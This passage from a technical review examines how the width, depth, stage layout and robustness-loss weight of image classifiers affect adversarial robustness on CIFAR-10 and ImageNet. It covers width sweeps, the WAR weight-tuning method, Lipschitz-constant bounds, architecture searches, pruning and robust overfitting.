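At λ = 1, the wider network's clean accuracy is 0.20 points lower than the narrower network's, and its robust accuracy is 0.75 points lower. The difference in clean accuracy is almost certainly due to chance, since it is a quarter of the spread between the wider network's runs, and the wider network has higher clean accuracy at every other value of λ, by 1.2 to 1.9 points. The difference in robust accuracy is less likely to be due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a t-test on three runs of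 each network gives a p-value of about 0.08. That is weak evidence alone, but the wider network's robust accuracy is also lower at the next three values of λ, by 0.7 to 1.1 points.

With TRADES, it is doubtful that the wider network lost any robustness. The drop of 0.27 points at λ = 6 is smaller than the wider network's spread of 0.39. Wu and colleagues also ran three other attacks on networks trained at this weight (FAB and Square Attack from AutoAttack, and an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss), and width 10 did better than width 5 under all three. Under FAB, the strongest of them, robust accuracy was 52.13% at width 5 and 52.68% at width 10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the wider network's robust accuracy was 0.25 points lower under PGD but 0.3 to 1.0 points higher under the other attacks. PGD apparently overestimated the narrower network's robustness more, by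 enough to reverse the ranking. Wu and colleagues give no such comparison for plain adversarial training, so the evidence for the larger drops in the table comes only from PGD.

Other width sweeps show no clearer case of clean and robust accuracy both falling. Across the twelve sizes that Gowal and colleagues trained, clean accuracy improved as the networks grew, and the few dips in robust accuracy were small. Kurakin and colleagues varied the size of an ImageNet network with and without adversarial training. They measured robustness as the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy, which peaked at an intermediate size for networks without adversarial training. Clean accuracy kept rising with size in all their experiments, though more and more slowly.

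On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared a 50-layer WideResNet with one twice as wide, using a faster form of adversarial training at λ = 1. Stability fell, as it had on CIFAR-10, from 72.29% to 70.10%, but robust accuracy rose from 38.34% to 51.65%. Clean accuracy, counting an image as correct when the right label is among the five highest scores, rose from 53.24% to 66.67%. Robustness seems to fall only when clean accuracy has nearly stopped improving and no longer offsets the loss of stability.

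A weak attack can also hide a loss of robustness or produce a false gain. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compares small CIFAR-10 networks that differ sixteenfold in width. Under PGD, with the total length of the perturbation limited to 1, the widest network appeared 10.14 points more robust than the narrowest. Much of this difference came from images on which PGD's gradient had vanished or was misleading because of the network's piecewise linear units. Correcting for both problems reduced the difference to 0.41 points. The weak attack favoured the wide network here but the narrower one in Wu and colleagues' TRADES experiments, so no standard correction can be applied to a width sweep that used only PGD.

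### Raising the robustness weight with width

If an unchanged λ gives a wider network the wrong balance, raising λ should help that network more than a narrow one. Wu and colleagues trained networks of each width using TRADES with six values of λ from 6 to 21. The best value was 9 for width 1, 12 for width 5 and 18 for width 10.

| | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at λ = 6 | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
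| Best λ | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| Robust accuracy at the best λ | 48.01% | 55.61% | 56.43% |
| Clean accuracy at the best λ | 73.78% | 81.59% | 82.21% |

Retuning λ adds 0.2 points at width 1, 1.2 at width 5 and 2.3 at width 10, and puts the widest network in the lead. The customary λ = 6 was tuned on ResNet-18, and researchers then applied it to much wider networks. In plain adversarial training, the best weight also rises with width, from 1.25 to 1.75 to 2. Because 2 is the highest weight tested, the optimum for width 10 may be higher. The score at λ = 2 also looks odd, because robust accuracy is 2.1 points higher than at λ = 1.75 while clean accuracy and stability barely change. By the identity above, this is possible only if the share of images that are neither correct nor stable nearly doubles, from 2.5% to 4.7%.

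The effect of width is clearer when the networks compared have equal clean accuracy. Width 5 at λ = 9 and width 10 at λ = 15 both classify 82.8% of unmodified images correctly. The wider network is slightly more stable, at 70.87% against 70.66%, and its robust accuracy is 0.6 points higher. Width 5 at λ = 12 and width 10 at λ = 21 also match in clean accuracy, and the wider network's robust accuracy is 0.5 points higher. So a wider network is less stable at the same λ, but not at the same clean accuracy. Widening a network without changing λ has much the same effect as lowering λ.

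Even with retuning, robust accuracy improves little beyond width 5. From width 1 to width 5, the parameter count grows about 25-fold and the best robust accuracy rises by 7.6 points, or 1.6 points per doubling of parameters. From width 5 to width 10, it rises by only 0.8 points, or 0.4 per doubling. An unsuitable robustness weight can explain why the curve turned down, but the flattening must have another cause.

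Wider networks also needed a larger weight in other settings. On CIFAR-100 the best weights were 6, 12 and 18, and changing the weight from 6 to 18 raised the widest network's robust accuracy from 30.48% to 32.98%. A DenseNet, in which every layer also receives the outputs of the layers before it, did best under PGD at λ = 6 when narrow and at λ = 12 when wide, although the higher weight added only 0.3 points for the wide one. The best value also depends on the training method. With adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training, WRN-34-10 did best at λ = 12. This raised robust accuracy from 59.01% to 59.34% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, which is a poor trade for most purposes.

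Few other experiments on size retune for each width, which matters when interpreting their results. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues report using a TRADES loss with a weight of 5 for every network width in their scaling study. They used far more training data than Wu and colleagues, so the best weight may have changed less with width, but a fixed weight could still make their largest networks perform somewhat worse than they would with a retuned one.

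### Width Adjusted Regularization

Wu and colleagues designed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR) to find a suitable weight for a wide network in a single training run. They assume that the best ratio between the clean loss and the penalty is roughly the same at every width, although the weight that produces this ratio varies with width.

The procedure starts with a thin network, which is cheap to train. In their example it has a widening factor of 0.5. They tune λ on it by hand, find that 6 works best, and record the ratio of clean loss to penalty when training converges. This target ratio, ζ, is 30. The wide network then starts training with λ = 0. At each step the algorithm computes the perturbed images, measures the clean loss and the penalty, and updates the weight before it updates the network:

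$$\lambda_t = \max\Big(\lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\Big(\zeta - \frac{\text{clean loss}}{\text{penalty}}\Big),\; 0\Big)$$

With α = 0.1, a ratio of 29 raises λ by 0.1 and a ratio of 32 lowers it by 0.2. A wide network tends to have a low clean loss and a high penalty, so its ratio falls below the target and λ rises until the ratio returns to the target. Training then updates the network's parameters with an ordinary gradient step on the clean loss plus λ times the penalty.

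| Network | λ found by hand | λ from WAR | Robust accuracy, by hand | Robust accuracy, WAR | GPU hours, by hand | GPU hours, WAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 9.12 | 48.01% | 48.06% | 72 | 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 14.37 | 55.61% | 55.62% | 120 | 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 16.43 | 56.43% | 56.46% | 192 | 50 |

The WAR hours include 18 for tuning the thin network. For WRN-34-10, the search by hand takes nearly four times as many hours as WAR, and their results differ by no more than the spread between runs. Someone training several wide networks would need to tune the thin network only once.

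The improvement is smaller under AutoAttack. WRN-34-10 reached 54.73% with WAR, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. Some of this difference may come from the learning-rate schedule, because Wu and colleagues halved the rate at every epoch after the 75th to limit robust overfitting. With 500,000 extra images, WAR gave 60.02% for WRN-28-10 and 61.84% for WRN-28-20. That is a gain of 1.8 points for four times the parameters, or 0.9 per doubling, similar to the gains Gowal and colleagues found without adjusting the weight.

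### Does sensitivity grow with the square root of width?

Wu and colleagues also propose a reason why wider networks are less stable. They argue that the local Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the size of the steepest input gradient in the box, grows in proportion to √(mH), where m is the network's width and H its depth. If so, doubling the width would make the loss about 41% more sensitive to changes in the input.

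The argument relies on the neural tangent kernel, a tool for analysing very wide networks. Such a network can fit its training data while each weight moves only slightly from its random starting value, and it behaves almost like a linear function of its weights throughout training, which theorists call lazy training. Wu and colleagues consider a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They hold the first and last layers fixed and let the weights of each other layer move a total distance of at most R/√m, where R is a constant. The input gradient is then a product of weight matrices, with an on/off switch at each unit. They split this gradient into its value at the start of training and the change since then. They take a bound of order √(mH) on the starting value from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial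 Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. The change stays below the same order as long as the weights move little and the perturbation is tiny.

The proof applies only to perturbations far smaller than any in the experiments. It needs ε to be less than a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³, and this divisor is about 4 × 10¹¹ for a network with H = 34 layers of m = 640 units. By comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation box extends to a distance of about 0.06 from a mid-grey image rescaled to length 1.

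The factor √m also depends on a scaling convention. Gao and colleagues draw the hidden layers' weights with a variance of 2/m but the output layer's weights with a variance of 1, so the vector of m output weights has a length of about √m, which enters the bound directly. Much of the theory instead divides the network's output by √m, which removes the bound's dependence on width. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change any label, so this dependence on width cannot by itself make a classifier easier to fool. It could still matter indirectly, because the scale of the scores affects the balance between the two terms of the loss.

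Even without rescaling, a bound of order √m is a loose upper limit for random networks. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m units, the gradient is the sum, over the active units, of each unit's output weight times its input weights. About m/2 units are active, and each adds a random term with a variance of 2/m to every one of the gradient's d components. Each component therefore has a variance of about 1, and the gradient has a length of about √d. Doubling the width doubles the number of terms but halves the variance of each, so the length stays the same. Multiplying the largest possible effects of the layers gives √m because it ignores the cancellation between random terms.

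Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks*, proved that this holds for the steepest gradient at any input, not just the gradient at a typical one. With one hidden layer and the same random weights as in Gao and colleagues' set-up, the Lipschitz constant is of order √d at any width. For deeper networks, their upper limit still grew slowly, as the square root of the logarithm of width. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, removed this dependence for sufficiently wide networks without bias terms (constants added at each unit). Their upper and lower limits agree up to a constant factor and neither depends on width, even when the Lipschitz constant is defined for an attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε. Sensitivity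 in a random network therefore does not grow with the square root of width.

Wu and colleagues' argument applies to the lazy regime, where trained networks stay close to random ones. This weakens it as an explanation, because such networks can be easy to attack. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied networks with d inputs, one hidden layer of width m and an output divided by √m. For an image of length 1, the output has a size of about 1 and the gradient a length of about √d, so a single gradient step of length about 1/√d is enough to change the label. They proved that every such network, even with adversarial training, is wrong on at least 90% of attacked inputs if its weights stay close to their starting values. The proof covers only widths between about d^2.4 and an upper limit that grows almost exponentially with d. For CIFAR-10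 images, which have 3,072 inputs, the lower limit exceeds the upper one unless the unspecified constants are very favourable. In their experiments, however, robust accuracy rose as they let the weights move further from the start. A network with 56% robust accuracy has therefore probably left the lazy regime. Theoretical results for that regime also disagree on whether greater width reduces robustness. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on average sensitivity that stops growing once a network is wide enough.

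Measurements on trained networks are better evidence than the bound. Wu and colleagues recorded the largest input gradient of the loss over ten attack steps throughout TRADES training, for networks with widening factors of 1, 3, 5 and 10. The values ranged from roughly 50 to 350 and were generally larger for wider networks. A square-root law would make the value at factor 10 about 3.2 times the value at factor 1, but Wu and colleagues did not fit a curve to check this. Huang and colleagues also measured a lower Lipschitz constant and better stability after they reduced the width or depth of a network's last stage.

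*On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) and *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) both report a different pattern under ordinary training. As networks grow, estimates of the Lipschitz constant rise to a peak near the size at which a network can just fit its training data, then fall. This pattern is called double descent, a term usually applied to test error. The second paper shows it in settings that include convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10. Fitting perturbed images takes a larger network than fitting the originals, so Wu and colleagues' networks may all have been on the rising side of such a peak. If so, much wider networks would become less sensitive again, but nobody has tested this with adversarial training at a fixed robustness weight.

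The wider networks' larger gradients may also be a result of their higher penalty rather than its cause. The penalty cannot exceed ε times the steepest gradient in the box, so a network that ends training with a high penalty must have steep gradients somewhere in it. Training at a fixed λ would then produce both, because the wider network reaches a lower clean loss by trading it for a higher penalty. Measuring each network's gradients after training at its own best λ would help separate the two explanations. If the wider network still had much steeper gradients, width itself would be the likelier cause.

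## Depth, and where in the network the parameters sit

WRN-34-10 (depth 34, width factor 10) has 46 million parameters, with about 2 million in the first of its three stages, 9 million in the second and 35 million in the third. In the standard layout, all three stages have the same number of blocks, but the number of channels doubles from one stage to the next, so a block in the third has 16 times as many parameters as one in the first. Making such a network deeper or wider therefore adds most of the new parameters to the last stage.

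Compute is spread much more evenly across the stages than parameters are. Each filter is applied at a quarter as many positions as in the stage before, which cancels the fourfold growth in weights per layer. Moving a block from the third stage to the first removes 7 million parameters but hardly changes the compute. Two networks with equal parameter counts can therefore differ greatly in depth and compute.

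### The grid of 125 layouts

Huang and colleagues trained 125 variants of WRN-34-10 that differ only in the number of blocks in each stage. Robust accuracy was only weakly related to the number of parameters. It varied by about 6 points among networks with about 20 million parameters, and some networks with more than 80 million were less robust than some with 20 million. Calculating the parameter counts shows that every network above 80 million has nine blocks in its last stage. The standard layout, with five blocks in each stage, ranked 45th in robust accuracy.

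The five most robust networks all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages. It reached about 54% with half the parameters of the standard layout, which reached about 52%. It needs slightly more compute, because it has 17 blocks instead of 15. A network with one, one and three blocks would have the same 22 million parameters as the best network but need less than a third of the compute. Part of the 6-point spread among networks of equal size may therefore reflect a difference between shallow and deep networks.

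Huang and colleagues also varied one stage at a time, keeping the other two at five blocks. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Changing the width had much the same effect. Narrowing the last stage from a widening factor of 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy to about 54% and left only 17 million parameters. Narrowing it further, to 2, lowered robust accuracy again, and a network with no last stage was 2 points less robust than the standard one. The last stage is therefore necessary, but the standard one is too large for this recipe. None of 25 combinations of shortening and narrowing the last stage did better than narrowing alone.

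Because there is only one result per layout, some of the lead held by the best of the 125 networks is probably luck. Repeated runs of a single network typically differ by a few tenths of a point, which is too little to explain a 6-point spread but enough to reorder the top five.

### Scaling the narrower layout

Huang and colleagues then started from the layout with widening factors of 10, 10 and 4. They multiplied all three factors by values from 0.25 to 2 and trained each network with plain adversarial training.

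| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 1 | 1.07M | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.27M | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.05M | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15, 15, 6 | 38.33M | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.12M | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The network with 4.27 million parameters is more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, which has more than ten times as many. The first quadrupling of size adds 3.2 points of robust accuracy and the second adds 0.9. From 38 to 68 million parameters the gain is only 0.02 points, although clean accuracy still rises by 0.44. Robust accuracy levels off in this layout but does not fall, even though nobody adjusted the training recipe for the larger networks. Wu and colleagues did see it fall with width under plain adversarial training, a loss they repaired by retuning λ. A better layout may therefore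 avoid that loss, but it did not prevent the plateau.

The largest network scored 55.35% at its best checkpoint but only 51.08% at the end of training, so the choice of when to stop training matters far more here than the last doubling of size.

Huang and colleagues called this largest network WRN-34-R and compared it with WRN-34-12, a standard network with 66 million parameters. Under AutoAttack, WRN-34-R scored 50.03% to WRN-34-12's 49.18% with plain adversarial training, 53.46% to 51.83% with TRADES, and 61.56% to 60.96% with 500,000 extra images. With plain adversarial training, the new layout's lead was only 0.85 points under AutoAttack, compared with 2.3 points under PGD.

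WRN-34-R has the same number of parameters as WRN-34-12 but uses about twice the compute, because its early stages are much wider. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, a separate group, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), counted 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R and 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12. They retrained both with TRADES, three times each, and got AutoAttack scores of 53.23% and 51.97%. Their WRN-46-14, a standard network with about the same compute as WRN-34-R and nearly twice its parameters, scored 52.63%. The new layout therefore gained 1.3 points at equal parameters but only 0.6 at equal compute.

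Some gains in robustness come without extra compute. Narrowing the last stage of WRN-34-10 reduced its compute and made it more robust. The same change to VGG-11, an older convolutional network without shortcuts, cut its parameters from 9.2 million to 5.8 million and raised its AutoAttack score from 39.84% to 40.65%.

### The layer-product bound

Huang and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between capacity and sensitivity. Larger networks can fit more complicated data, but in their account they also have larger Lipschitz constants. Their argument multiplies the largest possible effects of the layers. A weight matrix can stretch a change in its input by at most its largest singular value, and common activation functions such as ReLU never enlarge a change. If the weights from a layer of h_in units to a layer of h_out units are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation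 σ, the largest singular value is on average at most (√h_in + √h_out)σ. For a network with n layers of weights, this gives an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant:

$$L(f) \le \prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j$$

Whether this bound grows with width depends on σ. Suppose every layer has h units, so each factor is 2√h·σ. If σ stays at 0.05, a layer of 100 units contributes 2 × 10 × 0.05 = 1, and a layer of 400 units contributes 2. Over ten layers, quadrupling the width multiplies the bound by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. But ReLU networks are usually initialised with σ² = 2/h, so wider layers start with smaller weights. Each factor is then 2√h × √(2/h) = 2√2, or about 2.83, at any width.

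| Width | Layers of weights | Bound with σ = 0.05 | Bound with σ² = 2/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 32,768 |
| 400 | 10 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 100 | 20 | 1 | about 1.07 billion |
| 400 | 20 | about 1.05 million | about 1.07 billion |

So with the usual initialisation, only depth raises the bound. Huang and colleagues plotted the weights of three layers in a trained WRN-34-10 to check that the weights were roughly Gaussian. These plots cannot show whether the weights are independent or, since they come from a network of one width, how σ changes with width.

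As with width, the product bound overstates how fast the Lipschitz constant grows with depth, because the directions that successive random layers stretch most almost never line up. The bound grows exponentially, but Dirksen and colleagues proved that the true constant of wide random networks without bias terms grows only as √ln(eL), where L is the number of hidden layers and e is the base of natural logarithms. Going from 10 to 20 hidden layers raises this quantity by 10%, from 1.82 to 2.00, but multiplies the product bound by 32,768. The proof requires a very wide network, with a width of at least the order of the input size times L⁶. With bias terms, the upper limit they proved grows with the square root of depth, still far slower than the product.

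Zhu and colleagues found that the effect of depth on average sensitivity depends on the initialisation. In the lazy regime, depth raises sensitivity with σ² = 2/h and lowers it with LeCun initialisation, which sets σ² = 1/h. Some of this difference is again due to scale. Halving the variance divides the signal by √2 at every layer, so after ten layers the scores and their gradients are both 32 times smaller, which does not by itself make the network harder to fool.

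### Where the measurements depart from the bound

For convolutional networks, Huang and colleagues derive a version of the bound that also depends on grid size. With 3 × 3 filters and the same σ everywhere, a typical layer of WRN-34-10 contributes a factor of about 784σ in the first stage, 537σ in the second and 354σ in the third. Removing a layer from the first stage should therefore lower the bound most. But in the experiments, cutting the first stage made networks less robust and only cuts to the last stage made them more robust, so the bound cannot explain where the parameters should go.

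Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity. For each test image, they used PGD to look for the largest change in a block's output relative to the change in the input, then averaged over the images. Sensitivity rose from block to block within a stage and dropped at the start of each new stage. Narrowing the first stage lowered the sensitivity of that stage's blocks but not of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered the whole network's sensitivity but did not improve clean accuracy, perturbation stability or robust accuracy. Only cuts to the last stage both lowered sensitivity and improved robustness. WRN-34-R was more sensitive than WRN-34-12 in its first two stages, but its narrow last stage more than offset this, so its final scores were less sensitive.

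Some of these patterns follow from the definition of the measure, which adds up the absolute changes in all of a block's outputs. In WRN-34-10, a block has 163,840 outputs in the first stage, 81,920 in the second and 40,960 in the third. The total would therefore halve at each new stage even if the average change per output stayed the same. Narrowing a stage also lowers its total, because its blocks then have fewer outputs. The final scores don't have this problem, because there are always ten of them.

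Huang and colleagues conjecture that the last stage has the most influence because it is closest to the output. The result for the second stage suggests that, to improve robustness, a cut must both lower sensitivity and leave the network able to fit the perturbed images. The early stages seem to have little capacity to spare.

### Deeper and narrower on a fixed budget

The 125-layout grid changes parameters and compute along with depth, so it cannot show whether depth or width helps more at a given parameter count or amount of compute. In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) held the number of parameters near 26 million, the size of ResNet-50, and trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet. ResNet-50's four stages have three, four, six and three blocks. The best layout they found had five, eight, 13 and one, which raised robust accuracy from 30.43% to 33.33% under 10-step PGD with ε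 = 4/255. Removing two large blocks from the last stage freed enough parameters for 13 smaller ones earlier in the network. A short last stage therefore also works on ImageNet with a different kind of block, although the new layout needs about 1.7 times as much compute as ResNet-50.

Peng and colleagues then made the network deeper and narrower, keeping roughly the same proportions between stages and the same number of parameters. The table gives most of their results.

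| Blocks in each stage | Total blocks | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 1 | 8 | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2, 4, 7, 1 | 14 | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
| 5, 8, 13, 1 | 27 | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8, 12, 20, 2 | 42 | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10, 16, 26, 2 | 54 | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
| 20, 32, 52, 4 | 108 | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

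Depth helps only up to about 27 blocks. The 54-block network collapsed but the 108-block network did not, so the collapse probably doesn't mark a limit on depth. Peng and colleagues used a fast form of adversarial training with single-step attacks for these comparisons. They attribute the collapse to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly learns to resist the single-step attack and loses its resistance to longer ones. The jump in clean accuracy fits this explanation. The 108-block network was still 1.7 points less robust than the 27-block one, perhaps because its layers were too narrow.

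Huang, Lu and colleagues held compute fixed instead. They first trained 343 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the number of blocks per stage and 512 that differed only in widening factors. They describe the correlation between size and robustness as insubstantial, but it seems substantial for depth, whose rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.22 for width. Ignoring ties, this means that the deeper network was more robust in about 78% of pairs, and the wider one in about 61%.

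The most robust networks again had small last stages. Their average ratio was 2 : 2 : 1 for the number of blocks and 2 : 2.5 : 1 for the widening factors. A block takes about the same compute in every stage, so extra compute alone does not explain why the most robust networks had short last stages.

Huang, Lu and colleagues then varied the balance between total blocks and total widening factor at a fixed number of operations. Robust accuracy rose until blocks made up about 70% of the sum of the two, then fell quickly. In WRN-34-10, which has 15 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, blocks make up only 33%. At 5 billion operations, their rule gives a network with 35 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3.

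Both studies therefore favour networks that are deeper and narrower than the standard ones, up to a limit, and Gowal and colleagues' results across twelve sizes suggested the same. *Robust Principles* (2023) also recommends an optimal range for depth and width instead of an extreme. The studies differ on how to use a larger parameter budget. Huang, Lu and colleagues keep the share of blocks at 70% at every size, so depth and width grow together. Peng and colleagues found that adding depth helped more when going from 26 to 46 million parameters, and adding width helped more when going from 46 to 104 million.

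| Change to the 46-million-parameter network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9M | 64.40% | 42.06% |
| Wider | 104.1M | 66.08% | 43.81% |
| 44 blocks instead of 37, and somewhat wider | 104.1M | 64.91% | 43.09% |
| 54 blocks instead of 37, and somewhat wider | 104.1M | 65.28% | 42.85% |
| 7 × 7 filters instead of 3 × 3 | 103.9M | 64.08% | 40.70% |

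The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because growing in depth first and then in width also produces a network that is both deeper and wider. In the last row, more than doubling the parameters by enlarging the filters lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.4, and robust accuracy also fell at ε = 2/255 and 8/255. Using the same number of parameters for width raised both clean and robust accuracy. This was a single result with single-step training, and the drop in clean accuracy is small enough to be chance. But it shows that a reversal can depend on where the new parameters go as well as on how many there are.

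Peng and colleagues trained their final networks with full multi-step adversarial training. The networks with 26, 46 and 104 million parameters scored 44.14%, 46.26% and 48.94% under AutoAttack. The score rose by an average of 2.4 points per doubling of parameters, with no sign of a plateau, although they chose a new layout at each size.

On CIFAR-10, a better design raised robust accuracy at every model size tested, but accuracy still rose little with size. Huang, Lu and colleagues combined their scaling rule with a new residual block to build RobustResNets. They compared these with standard WideResNets of equal compute, training both with TRADES and testing them with AutoAttack.

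| Operations per image | WideResNet parameters | WideResNet robust accuracy | RobustResNet parameters | RobustResNet robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 billion | 36.5M | 51.66% | 19.2M | 54.42% |
| about 10 billion | 66.5M | 51.97% | 39.0M | 55.49% |
| 19 to 20 billion | 128M | 52.63% | 75.9M | 55.84% |
| about 39 billion | 267M | 52.80% | 147M | 56.29% |

The smallest RobustResNet beats the largest WideResNet by 1.6 points with one fourteenth of the parameters. But each doubling of parameters adds only 0.6 points to the RobustResNets and 0.4 to the WideResNets.

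Most of the difference between the families comes from the block. When Huang, Lu and colleagues put the new block into WRN-70-16 and kept the standard layout, robust accuracy under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss rose from 54.52% to 57.78%, with 270 million parameters. The largest RobustResNet, which has the same block and the new layout, scored 57.9% with 147 million, so at this size the new layout removed nearly half the parameters and barely changed robustness. The scaling rule alone added about 2 points with the ordinary block, so the gains from the block and the scaling rule overlap. High robustness also doesn't require an uneven layout, since the current leader on CIFAR-10, a very deep WRN-94-16 trained on far more data, has equal stages.

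The early stages may also help because they work on a finer grid, which preserves more image detail. Peng and colleagues found support for this when they removed a pooling layer near the input of ResNet-50, so that the following layers worked at higher resolution. Robust accuracy rose from 30.43% to 32.86% without any new parameters. But networks with only three stages were no more robust than those with four, even though they spend much more compute on fine grids.

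### Removing parameters after training, or adding them during it

If smaller last stages work as well or better, large networks may never have needed the extra parameters. Researchers can test this by pruning, which means deleting weights or whole filters, usually after training, and then training the rest a little further. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) reviewed 26 pruning methods designed to preserve robustness. They expect pruning to be harder for robust networks than for ordinary ones, because fewer parameters have to maintain a more complicated decision boundary.

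*Pruning in the Face of Adversaries* (2021) describes experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 in which robustness fell as pruning removed more of the network. Yet a large network pruned after training was more robust than an unpruned network with a similar number of parameters. This suggests that robustness doesn't depend on parameter count alone, and that some of the capacity matters during training even if the finished network can do without it.

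Pruning still reduces accuracy, either under attack or on clean inputs. In leaderboard results that Huang and colleagues reproduce, a WRN-28-10 pruned with a method called Hydra scored 57.14% under AutoAttack, while an unpruned WRN-28-10 trained with the same kind of extra data scored 59.53%. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also describes networks that became more robust after losing 80% to 94% of their weights, but their clean accuracy fell. These networks may simply have made the usual trade of clean accuracy for robustness. Many claims in this literature also rest on weak tests. Piras and colleagues found that only nine of the 26 methods had AutoAttack results.

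Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPE*, instead added parameters during training. They started with a ResNet-18 whose blocks had a quarter of their normal internal width. At intervals, they widened the block whose output under attack varied in the most independent directions relative to its internal width. New channels began with no influence on the output, so each expansion left the network's predictions almost unchanged. Depth stayed fixed, so the experiment provides evidence about where to add width but doesn't compare adding width with adding depth.

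| Method | Compute relative to ResNet-18 | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilised training, fixed size | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilised training, growth in a fixed order | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
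| Stabilised training, guided growth (GRAPE) | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

GRAPE's network has 21.4% fewer parameters than ResNet-18 but uses almost the same compute. Each weight takes more operations in the earlier blocks, where the feature maps have higher resolution, so GRAPE's automatic growth procedure must have put relatively more width there, much as the hand-designed layouts do.

Stabilised training, which smooths the loss around the current weights and needs no change in network size, accounts for 4.35 of the 5.2 points of robustness gained between the first and last rows. The fairest test of growth compares the two stabilised networks that end with exactly the ResNet-18 architecture. Growth adds 0.47 points in that comparison. With one result per method and no AutoAttack test, that difference is too small to show that a network grown in stages becomes more robust than one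 trained at full size from the start.

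## Training data and overfitting as the limit on larger models

Once a network can fit every perturbed training image, extra parameters help only if they improve its accuracy on new images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it classified nearly all of its perturbed training images correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On MNIST, robust accuracy reached around 90%, with only a small gap between training and test images. The CIFAR-10 network had enough capacity to fit its 50,000 training images, but its robustness on them did not fully carry over to new images.

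### Robust overfitting

Training for too long rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary training, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it reduces robust test accuracy in adversarial training. They trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set, and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error (100% minus robust test accuracy) dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although error on the perturbed training images was still falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

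| Dataset | ε | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

"Best" means the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. On the first three datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly after that checkpoint, so the drop in robust accuracy came entirely from lower stability. On CIFAR-10, the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from 66% to 56%. Wu and colleagues also attributed the overfitting in their runs mainly to declining stability.

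The simplest remedy is early stopping, keeping the checkpoint that does best on a few held-out images. With it, plain adversarial training did as well as TRADES. Penalties on large weights and two kinds of image augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only more data clearly improved on it. Adding 500,000 images lowered the best robust error of a ResNet-18 from 46.7% to 40.2%.

### Width and training time

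In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found that as a network grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. OpenAI's summary of that work, also titled *Deep double descent*, places the peak where the network can only just fit its training set.

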